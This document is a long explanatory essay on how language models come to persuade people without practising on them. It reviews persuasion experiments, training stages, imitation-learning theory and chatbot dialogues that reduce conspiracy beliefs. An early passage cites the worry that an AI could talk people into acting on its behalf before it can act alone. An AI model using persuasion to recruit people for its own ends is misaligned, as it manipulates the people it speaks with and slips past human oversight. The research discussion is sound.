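# Persuasion and social skill in language models that never practised on people

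## What is claimed, and what counts as practice?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it learns to do so mostly by predicting how existing text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with some further training. In recent years researchers have asked these programs to change people's minds about policies, conspiracy theories and charities, and in controlled studies the programs now do so at least as well as people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots moved opinions further than champion debaters and professional fundraisers did in typed conversations.

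The result bears on a dispute about the risks of AI. Persuasion is one of several social skills, along with deception and negotiation, and a program that fully mastered them could do harm without a body. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the worry that an AI could talk people into acting on its behalf before it can act in the world alone. Some people expect AI to develop such skill late, because it cannot easily practise on people. Others reply that AI already has it and acquired it without practice. How much they disagree depends on what counts as practice.

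### Why social skill might come slowly

The sceptical argument goes like this.

1. Deep learning, the technique behind language models, needs far more examples than a person does to learn a skill.
2. For a social skill, the examples have to be interactive trials: attempts on a live or simulated person whose outcome goes back to the learner.
3. Trials on real people are scarce, slow and expensive.
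4. Simulated people react differently from real ones, so what works on them may fail elsewhere.
5. An AI will therefore acquire dangerous social skill slowly, however fast it improves at mathematics or programming.

Language models train on far more text than the words a person hears and reads while growing up. The essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) estimates that a person takes in roughly 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood (a token is a word or a piece of one). Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly fifty thousand to a million times as many. Models also practise far more. A student does a textbook exercise once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions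 whether the comparison is fair, noting that language models get more out of limited data when they go through it four times. That would reduce the difference in data but not eliminate it.

Trials on people are harder to get than text, especially when the interactions are long. Barak and Edelman explain why in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). If a learner finds out whether it succeeded only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end, it gets a useful signal with probability (1 − *p*)^*H*. When *p* is 10%, that probability is about 35% for ten steps and about 0.5% for fifty. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can do that with a customer or a voter. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor note that AlphaZero mastered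 chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly each round of road experience could grow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to set hard limits on experiments with people too.

Scarcity limits practice at persuasion that takes months much more than practice at short conversations about a policy. A thousand attempts at 14 minutes each, the median length in the debaters' contest, would take about 230 hours of listeners' time. Hackenburg and colleagues collected nearly 19,000 conversations for a single paper, and a large company could pay for many times that number.

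Sceptics have good recent evidence against the obvious way round the shortage, which is to practise on simulated people. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 British participants for their stance on three topics, showed them Reddit comments, and asked again. Six models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality answers and starting opinion. Five of the six were about right on average, with no systematic lean in either direction. But the models changed their stance more often than the people did, and by smaller amounts, and they could not identify which comments people had found convincing. That last failure is the most serious for training a persuader, because the simulated partner would reward the wrong arguments. When the models also had to generate the starting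 opinions, the simulation failed altogether.

According to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), people respond more to new content and assertive language, while models favour replies that stick close to the topic and look well formatted. A persuader that practised on models might therefore become very good at formatting its replies. It might also overestimate its own success. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulators and found that the simulators made the tasks too easy and gave uniformly positive feedback, while real users voiced their dissatisfaction.

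Barak and Edelman think that extra intelligence adds little to persuasion, and give the example of a dog that will not give up a bone. Narayanan and Kapoor think that trained people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. Neither objection rests on a lack of practice, so no amount of practice would answer it.

### The reply

A commenter under another LessWrong post, *Slightly super persuasion will do*, suspects that the feedback loop for training persuasion is long, but doubts their own scepticism all the same. Models, the commenter observes, already write persuasive comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. That is the reply in embryo. In full it runs:

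1. In controlled studies, language models already change minds as well as people do, or better.
2. Their developers did not have them practise persuasion on anyone.
3. The skill must therefore have come from the text on which they trained.
4. So social skill needs neither simulation nor practice.

If this is right, it hardly matters that models need many examples, because they have plenty of text. The reply counts against the assumption that learning to influence people requires trial and error.

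The experimental findings are strong, but the inferences from them are weaker. A text predictor goes through a good deal of further training to become a finished chatbot, and some of that training draws on people's judgements, so the absence of persuasion practice does not by itself show that the skill came from text. Persuasion is also only one part of social skill. A second commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* objects that r/changemyview may attract people who expect reasoned debate, and that raw persuasion takes different abilities. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves attribute the chatbots' lead over the experts to how much information the chatbots deliver and how quickly, which is little evidence of tact.

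### Where attempts and outcomes enter a model's training

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and the stages differ in whether the model ever tries something and gets a result back.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually much the largest. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Each prediction has an outcome only in the sense that it is compared with that token. Nobody responds to the prediction, and it has no effect on how the text continues. But the text does contain many records of other people's attempts at persuasion. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, the original poster even confirms which replies changed their mind. How much a learner can get from such records without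 trying anything itself is a question for learning theory.

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained, and it is poor at conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives a base model the opening of a sentence about the American president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and fragments of a web page.

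All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers by predicting them token by token, as in pretraining, so it still does not try out answers of its own.

Unlike the earlier stages of training, preference training can give the model feedback on its own attempts. In the version that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, people compare answers and pick the better one. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. In the usual formula, if one answer scores *d* more than another, the probability that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The chatbot then writes many answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score estimates how much a reader would like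 the answer, not whether it would change their mind, because the raters only reported which answers they preferred. A popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization, adjusts the model directly from the stored comparisons, without having it write new answers.

Recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. This is practice in the full sense, but it involves no people. Some researchers have assistants practise on simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that another language model usually plays the user, despite growing evidence that these simulated users are too predictable and too cooperative.

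The prompt comes last. It is the written instructions that a model receives at the time of use, and it does not change the model's parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues used prompts to tell their chatbots to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had done best in earlier work. Each conversation was an attempt at persuasion, and the chatbot could adapt to the listener's replies. But it did not receive the listener's final rating, and it retained nothing for the next conversation. The human persuaders did not see their ratings either, apart from some debaters who later had coaching, but they could at least remember how the last conversation had gone.

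### Three readings of "without practice"

"Without practice" can mean that the model was trained without any feedback from people, which is true of base models but of hardly any commercial chatbot. It can also mean that nobody trained the model to be persuasive, whatever other feedback it had. Or it can mean only that the model had never received results from its own attempts at the specific task, such as persuading strangers to donate to a given charity.

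A model can meet one of these conditions without meeting another. A model that practised persuasion on simulated listeners might have had no feedback from people but plenty of training aimed at persuasion. A model trained to argue about taxes and then used for fundraising would have had persuasion training but no earlier attempts at fundraising.

Human feedback certainly helped to shape ChatGPT-4o, for example, which was one of the persuaders in the contest with the debaters. Lambert credits preference training with ChatGPT's success from its first release. It is quite possible that OpenAI never rewarded the model for changing anyone's opinion, though outsiders cannot check this. If so, and if the researchers gave it only a prompt, with no earlier scored attempts at their ten policy questions, then it persuaded people without persuasion training or previous attempts at the task, but not without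 human feedback.

Preference training, in Lambert's description, makes a model's answers "reliable, warm, and engaging", which are useful qualities in a persuader. If persuasive skill comes from this training, the reply is wrong that text alone supplied it, and the sceptics are wrong about what is scarce, because companies already collect this kind of feedback to make their products pleasant. Lambert puts the data budgets that early open projects could not afford at around $100,000 to $1 million, which is a small sum for a leading laboratory.

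### How researchers measure persuasion

The persuadee is the person whose mind the persuader tries to change. In the usual design, persuadees rate their agreement with a statement, have a conversation, and rate it again. Hackenburg and colleagues used ten British policy positions and a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned each persuadee to a chatbot, a human persuader, or a control, in this case a conversation with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. The control matters because people's answers can drift when they are asked the same question twice. The persuasive effect is the difference in opinion after the conversation between the people who met a persuader and the control group, in percentage points of the scale. The team also preregistered its experiments, publicly fixing the design and analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to search for a flattering comparison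 afterwards.

An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Three groups of 200 people all start with an average agreement of 40.

| Conversation partner | Before | After | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 40 | 52 | 52 − 43 = 9 points |
| Human persuader | 40 | 48 | 48 − 43 = 5 points |
| Neutral chat (control) | 40 | 43 | none, by definition |

The chatbot beats the human by 4 points. Its 9 points are an average, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved up by nine points, or one person in ten may have moved up by ninety while the rest only drifted. In real studies the groups never start exactly level, so researchers adjust for each person's first answer.

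The invented study could also ask people to sign a petition. If 50 of the chatbot's 200 listeners sign (25%), compared with 30 of the 200 people in the control group (15%), the effect is 10 percentage points. These points measure the share of people who signed, rather than steps on an opinion scale as before.

Success at changing attitudes can be a poor guide to success at changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could persuade people to sign real petitions, counting only those who went on to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the second of its two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. In the first, the correlation between opinion change and signatures was only 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and conversation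 type. Prompting the chatbot to supply information about the issue worked well for changing opinions but came last of eight strategies for gaining signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did, which may partly explain the difference.

The measured effect also depends on when the second rating is taken. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the persuadees from their attitude experiments five to ten months later, 1.9 points remained of an initial 12.9-point effect. Everyone in these studies had also agreed to have the conversation, and Tadepalli points out that a doorstep canvasser can't count on that.

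The size of the sacrifice also matters. Adding a signature takes little effort, and a donation from a £1 study bonus, the measure of generosity in the fundraisers' contest, costs little. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest, and they note that people often give to charity of their own accord. A chatbot that raises more for Save the Children than professional fundraisers has outdone them at getting people to do something many were already willing to do.

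## How could predicting text teach a skill the model has never tried?

During pretraining, a language model incurs a penalty for every token it failed to expect. For a text made up of the tokens x₁ to x_T, the total is

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})],

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the prediction loss. With logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit: a token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing, one at 50% costs one bit, and one at 0.1% costs about ten. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, point out that lowering this loss is a special case of behaviour cloning, the most basic form of imitation learning. A behaviour cloner studies recordings of an expert and learns to predict the expert's next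 action. In a conversation, the next action is the next word.

A model can lower its loss on dialogue by representing what the speakers want, even though the loss formula contains nothing about people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads many sales transcripts in which the buyer complains about the price. Half of these buyers want a discount, and 90% of them go on to make an offer. The other half want a polite way out, and 90% of them say they will think about it. A model that can't tell the two kinds of buyer apart gives each continuation 50% and loses one bit every time. If it can tell them apart, perhaps because only the serious buyers asked about delivery, it gives the likelier continuation 90% and loses 0.47 bits on average. The same applies to predicting the seller's lines, which depend on what the seller wants and how the buyer seems to be reacting.

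Most tokens in a conversation depend on grammar and topic, and only a few depend on a buyer's motive, so a small model will find easier ways to lower its loss than learning about motives. Training on text prediction is a reason to expect social knowledge in large models, but it doesn't guarantee any particular amount.

### Is predicting people harder than imitating them?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on the dangers of AI, gives the best-known argument that this pressure continues past the human level. Predicting a line of dialogue is harder than writing a plausible one, because the predictor has to work out which of many plausible lines this particular speaker chose. Yudkowsky's simplest example is a list that gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Anyone can write such a list by multiplying, but predicting it requires factoring the product.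 Much other text, such as the results section of a scientific paper or a news story about events that nobody foresaw, is hard to predict for similar reasons. Predicting people's errors can also take more skill than making them. An actress who can guess which mistakes a character would make, and who makes them on stage, need not be as error-prone as the character.

Commenters objected that the post describes the training task, while its title makes a claim about the trained models. They also disputed the claim that the task is harder than being a human, because predicting text tolerably well may be easy even if predicting it almost perfectly is impossible. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, that human ability is not the upper limit on performance at the task, which is equally true of chess or calculating digits of pi. Read this way, the argument seems to rebut only the belief that a model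 must stop at the level of its sources because people wrote them, without showing that any model gets further.

### Other people's trial and error

Text also records what happened after people spoke. The forum r/changemyview records confirmed changes of mind, negotiation transcripts show whether the parties reached a deal, and sales manuals give advice drawn from years of failed pitches. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses scientific papers to make the general point that data from an experiment are still experimental data for someone who only reads the paper.

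A model can learn from forum threads which replies work, because that knowledge helps it predict whether the poster will concede. But the training loss weights failed arguments as heavily as successful ones, and failed arguments are more common. A base model continuing a thread will therefore tend to write the kind of reply people usually write. To get a better reply, the user has to draw on what the model has learned about outcomes, for instance by asking for a persuasive reply in the prompt.

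### Can an imitator outdo the people it imitates?

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level but probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence across many important topics. Both are pioneers of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They argue that the best human data are running out, and that existing data cannot contain discoveries that no one has made yet.

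In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe a mathematical version of this ceiling and a way round it. They call it transcendence when a model scores better than the best of the experts who produced its data. They first prove that a perfect imitator cannot do this if every expert is equally likely to have answered every question. In that case the model learns the average of the experts' behaviour, so its score is the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the highest one.

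Changing how the model chooses its words after training can make it better than the writers it learned from. A setting called temperature, *τ*, raises every probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose four replies are possible at some point in a conversation, and writers pick the best one 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. At temperature 1, the model does the same. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so the best reply gets 0.16/(0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or about 57%. Near 0, the model picks the best reply almost every time. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as a majority vote among the experts, which removes their occasional blunders because they blunder in different ways.

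Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on the text of human games from Lichess, limiting each model to games by players up to a certain rating. The models saw moves and results but never a board or the rules. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Most of the improvement came from relatively few positions. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games lacked variety. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. The moves in the stronger players' games were in fact less varied.

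The vote fails when many writers make the same error. If two replies in the example are swapped, so that 40% of writers lecture the listener and only 20% choose the reply that would work, the good reply falls from 20% to about 14% at temperature 0.5. Near 0, the model almost always lectures.

A further difficulty in conversation, mostly absent from chess, is that one idea can be worded in many ways. If 40% of writers use a good approach but split evenly among ten opening words, each of those words has a probability of only 4%. At low temperature, the model will favour a stock phrase that 20% of writers use, even though the good approach is twice as common. Zhang and colleagues found that a lower temperature helped several language models on a reading test, but the answers there are short phrases taken from an article. I would not expect it to help as much with a whole persuasive message.

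Combining specialists seems a more promising way to get a better persuader. The proof of the ceiling assumes that everyone writes about everything, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result may change without that assumption. If one writer gives good replies 90% of the time on taxes and 50% on vaccines, and another does the reverse, each averages 70% across the two subjects. But if each writes only about the subject they know better, a model that imitates both faithfully averages 90%, without any change of temperature. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They distinguish it from skill denoising, which removes errors, and from skill generalisation, in which a model combines what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could. They studied all three with simulated experts who each knew part of a network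 of facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped. Such breadth would suit a persuader that relies on information, as the chatbots in the debaters' contest did.

None of these routes produces a strategy that nobody has thought of. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their chess results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. AlphaZero, by contrast, found new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself, and people have since changed how they play. Silver and Sutton give a similar example from mathematics, in which the program AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more, with a formal proof system to check its work.

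A persuader can't use a proof system to check whether an argument worked. It would need what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, a signal that comes from an action's consequences rather than from an expert's opinion of it beforehand. In their example, the signal comes from a person who eats a cake rather than an expert who judges the recipe. In persuasion, it comes from a listener who reports a changed opinion. Threads on r/changemyview contain such reports, so a model can learn more from text than Silver and Sutton's contrast between human data and experience suggests. But the threads hold results only for arguments that people happened to try. Silver and Sutton imagine an AI trained on the thought of 300 years ago, which would have approached physics in Newton's terms and could have got past them only by testing its assumptions against the world. Similarly, if all salespeople share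 a false belief about buyers, a model that learns from sales manuals could correct it only by testing it on buyers.

That seriously limits what imitation can discover, but a model can beat a person in a typed conversation without discovering anything new if it avoids the person's mistakes and knows more about the subject.

### Do small errors grow over a long conversation?

An imitator learns from situations the expert got into. Once it makes a mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never faced, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that if an imitator errs with probability *ε* in situations typical of the expert, its total loss over *T* steps can exceed the expert's by up to *T*²*ε*, where loss is a penalty of at most one per step.

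Correction during practice can improve on this. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a method in which the imitator acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation that arose, and the imitator is trained again with those answers added to its data. The imitator learns what to do after its own mistakes. If it then errs with probability *ε* in the situations it gets itself into, its extra loss over *T* steps is at most *uTε*, where *u* is the most loss that a single wrong action can add even if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

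The difference matters far more in a long interaction, such as a business negotiation over several months, than in a short chat, where it is almost negligible. The table uses an error rate of one in a thousand and sets *u* to 1. Its last column comes from a formula by Kääriäinen, quoted by Ross and colleagues, for a sequence in which one wrong prediction leads to errors in the later ones.

| Length | Bound with correction (*uTε*) | Bound without correction (*T*²*ε*) | Expected mistakes in Kääriäinen's example |
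|---|---|---|---|
| 7 turns | 0.007 | 0.049 | 0.028 |
| 200 steps | 0.2 | 40 | 18 |

Setting *u* to 1 assumes that mistakes are easy to repair. Many mistakes in conversation are, because a speaker can apologise for a clumsy remark. But a negotiator who gets caught in a lie at step 10 may have ruined the other 190 steps, and an expert who takes over can't restore the trust. In that case *u* is close to *T*, and correction gives no better guarantee than plain imitation.

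The table treats each turn as a single decision. Counted in tokens, even a short chat takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and language models stay coherent over that length. So the worst case cannot be typical of them, and later theory helps to explain why. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse learners trained with the log loss, as language models are. This loss fits the probability of the whole sequence, because the log probabilities of the steps add up to the log probability of the sequence. Foster and colleagues prove that the amount of data an imitator needs then does not have to grow with length, provided that the model can represent the expert, that the complexity of the models under consideration stays limited (which sharing parameters between steps helps to ensure), and that the total reward stays within a fixed range, as when only the final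 deal counts. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse. Simplified tests on language generation gave similar results, with some complications.

The condition that the model can represent the expert is the doubtful one, since for a language model the "expert" is everybody who ever wrote anything. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when the condition fails, the penalty for length returns. The model that minimises the log loss can then be much worse than the best model available, by a factor that grows in proportion to the length *H* of the sequence. (They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two models give to whole sequences.)

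*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this happens. A model has a single parameter to cover two situations, one common and one that occurs once in *H* texts. The rare situation adds to the loss at each of its *H* tokens, which outweighs its rarity, so training fits the parameter to the rare situation. The model is then wrong about the common one, and more data does not help. Jiang and colleagues also found an efficient learning method that reduces the error amplification factor from *H* to about √*H*. For 200 steps, that is about 14 instead of 200, ignoring constants. They prove, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that no efficient method returning a model of the same kind can do better in general. These results are for simple linear models with only two possible tokens, so we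 can infer little from them about a chatbot's actual error rate.

In experiments, real chatbots do perform worse when a task is spread over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on six kinds of task, giving them the full instructions either at once or bit by bit in a simulated conversation. Performance was 39% lower on average in conversation. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts widened a great deal. They guessed at missing details, proposed a solution too early, and then kept building on it. This looks very much like compounding error, and *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports that explanation. On mathematics problems that arrived in pieces, models recovered part of the lost accuracy when the experimenters deleted the models' own earlier replies. When the replies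 were left in, a detail that a model had invented in one turn could cause errors in all the later ones.

There is some dispute about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to models misunderstanding what the user wants, not to a lack of ability, and report a method that considerably reduces it. This offers little reassurance about persuasion, which depends heavily on understanding what the other person wants. But the drop is not inevitable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. Most did worse when a question arrived over several turns, but at least one kept nearly all of its accuracy.

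*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long series of simple arithmetic steps. Ordinary models became more likely to err once their own errors were in the conversation. Models that reason at length before answering, and that had gone through reinforcement learning, did not have this problem. One explanation in the paper is that reinforcement learning trains a model to succeed at the task rather than continue the text in the most likely way. Another is that these models do not refer back to their earlier answers when they reason. If the first explanation is right, practice does help a model stay accurate after making mistakes, but the practice need not involve people. Problems with checkable answers might be enough, and companies have plenty of those. These tests cannot settle whether the benefit carries over from arithmetic to a long negotiation, because they did not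 require the models to win anyone's trust.

### What if the record leaves out the speaker's reasons?

Suppose a canvasser notices a "for sale" sign in a garden and so brings up property taxes, which interest the householder. The transcript does not mention the sign. A model trained on many such transcripts learns to associate talk of property taxes with interested householders. When it brings up taxes itself, it will predict interest without the evidence the canvasser had.

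Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this kind of mistake a delusion and illustrate it with a game in which one box contains a prize and another a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model then plays without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the chosen box always contained the prize in the recordings. The correct probability is one half. In the notation of causal inference, the model uses P(prize | choice), which is 1, when it should use P(prize | do(choice)), where "do" marks a choice made without the expert's knowledge.

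An imitator can keep making this mistake despite contrary evidence. In another of their examples, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that treats its own choice as if the expert had made it multiplies the odds that the chosen machine is the best one by six, which is 60% divided by 10%. A loss on that machine should divide the odds by three, so the odds still double overall, and the imitator is more confident in the machine after losing than it was before playing. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds, and in two of them such an imitator mostly kept playing a wrong machine. In three further runs, they had the model learn only from the results of its choices, and it found the best machine each time.

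They apply the argument directly to language models, where the missing information may be a writer's intention or emotional state. More data of the same kind does not supply it. They propose letting the model act and having the expert say what they would have done at that point, which is close to the correction scheme of Ross and colleagues. They regarded the general problem as unsolved for a learner that has only recordings. They also warn against the shortcut of choosing a desired outcome and letting the model fill in the actions that usually precede it. Suppose short, friendly replies on r/changemyview go mostly to posters who are already wavering. Such replies will be common in threads that end with a changed mind, so a model asked to continue a "successful" thread may write one to a poster who is not wavering at all.

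Lampinen and colleagues argue that a model can learn a strategy for finding things out by imitation alone. They built a small artificial world with five variables, A to E, that influence one another in a different pattern each time. An expert changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The model learned only by imitating recordings of this expert. D never influenced E in the recordings, but it did so strongly in the test, where the model had to choose its own actions. The model ran the experiments, found the new connection and used it to score close to the best possible. Simple rules of thumb, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value, explained its choices less well than the full strategy did.

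They then tried Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. The task, described in words, was to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt's four worked examples covered only two of these features, and the test used the third. Chinchilla succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The team had also selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar features. So the model had the ability after pretraining, but it needed a lot of help to use it.

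These results are compatible with those of Ortega and colleagues because the two experts differ. The expert with the boxes knows the answer in advance, and the recording does not show how. The expert with the variables starts out ignorant and finds the answer through experiments that are all in the recording. Conversations can be of either kind. A salesperson who asks what the customer needs, listens, and then recommends something learns about the customer within the transcript. The same is largely true of two strangers arguing on a forum, since neither knows much about the other beyond what they have written. An old friend who knows exactly when to drop a subject learned that over years, and a transcript of one evening does not show how. I expect text to teach the skill of learning about someone during a conversation much better than skill that depends on already knowing them. A sales manual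 also helps, because it states the reasons that a transcript omits, and Chinchilla needed explanations.

The listener's replies also limit the damage. Ortega and colleagues accept that delusions become negligible when the model's observations contain enough information about the hidden facts. A householder who replies that they are about to sell the house supplies the information the canvasser would have got from the sign. The risk is greatest with a listener who says little or hides what they think.

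Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues show that a learner which has only read about other people's attempts can make a sensible attempt of its own. Their experiments used small, tidy worlds, and they note that people, animals and programs can all learn considerably faster when they choose their own actions. They also expect models with some interactive training to develop more robust strategies than purely passive ones.

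## Can a model talk people out of beliefs they hold firmly?

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of persuasion. Psychologists have often argued that people believe in secret plots because it meets a need, such as feeling in control or feeling special, and have concluded that facts will not move someone who wants to believe. Believers also tend to know their subject, so someone who has read about the Kennedy assassination for years can usually out-argue a sceptic who hasn't studied it.

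Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too generic to address the particular evidence that each believer found convincing. A language model can respond to the version of a theory that each person believes. The article appeared in *Science* in September 2024, and several later experiments copy its design.

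### How the conversations worked

The participants were American adults who took online surveys for pay. They described in their own words a conspiracy theory they found credible, and then the evidence or events that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis excluded anyone who had not described a real conspiracy theory or whose rating was below 50.

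Participants were then randomly assigned to a treatment or control group, which determined what they would talk about. In the treatment group, GPT-4 Turbo received the person's theory, reasons and rating, and was instructed to "very effectively persuade" them, in simple language, that the theory lacked support. It could not search the web. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words. The control group had a similar conversation about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs.

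In the first experiment, with 774 people in the analysis, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Those participants had rated fifteen well-known conspiracy theories before naming their own, which might have suggested theories to them. A larger second experiment without that step had an effect of 12.3 points. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group, so most people who talked to the chatbot about their theory still thought it more likely true than false.

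The effect was smaller for the firmest believers. It was 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4) among people who gave the highest rating for how important their theory was to their view of the world. Costello and colleagues did not test people who take part in conspiracy groups or events.

The team contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant drift back towards the old belief. The effect was still 12.7 points if the 14% who did not return are assumed to have gone back to their starting point. The change may not be permanent, though, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of their own effect on policy opinions had gone after five to ten months.

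Some of the change spread to theories that nobody had discussed. Average belief in the fifteen well-known theories fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. For theories that a participant had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group. The control group's fall is probably because people picked for their high ratings tend to give lower ones the next time. In the second experiment, participants who had talked about their theory also became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it, but their intention to join a protest supporting it did not clearly change.

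A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from example conversations as true and one as misleading, but these claims were a small sample from thousands of conversations. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, an automated check rated 4% of another OpenAI model's claims against conspiracy theories as false, even though the model had been told to be accurate.

*Science* attached an editorial expression of concern to the article in 2026, after the authors reported errors in their analysis. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the screening rules in the article did not match those in the published code, and a code-merging error had added spliced rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand deposited corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, but belief still falls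 by about 20% of its starting level, and the drop still lasts two months. The figures above come from the original article, so some may shift slightly. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

### Is it the evidence that changes minds?

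A model told to persuade people can use sympathy and flattery as well as argument. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) gave 1,297 people one of eight versions of the conversation, this time with GPT-4, to find out what mattered. Belief fell even when the model kept its answers concise, and even when it offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. It made no difference whether participants knew that the model was meant to change their minds. The effect disappeared only when the model had to persuade people without presenting any counter-evidence.

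The experiment had about 160 people per version, so it could have missed modest differences among the versions that worked. The one version that failed is still informative, partly because it counters the common objection that participants in such experiments report what they think the researchers want to hear. People who talked to the chatbot without counter-evidence could have done this too, but their belief did not fall.

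Appealing to the listener's values does not seem to add much. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One version of the chatbot tailored its information to the person's claim, and another tailored its arguments to their values. Both reduced belief more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong, and the two versions did not differ significantly. If the model's success came from reading people well, I would have expected the version that addressed their values to do better. The participants who believed most strongly in election fraud changed the most, so having a political stake in the theory did not stop them from reconsidering it. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, also report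 success with beliefs closely tied to group identity.

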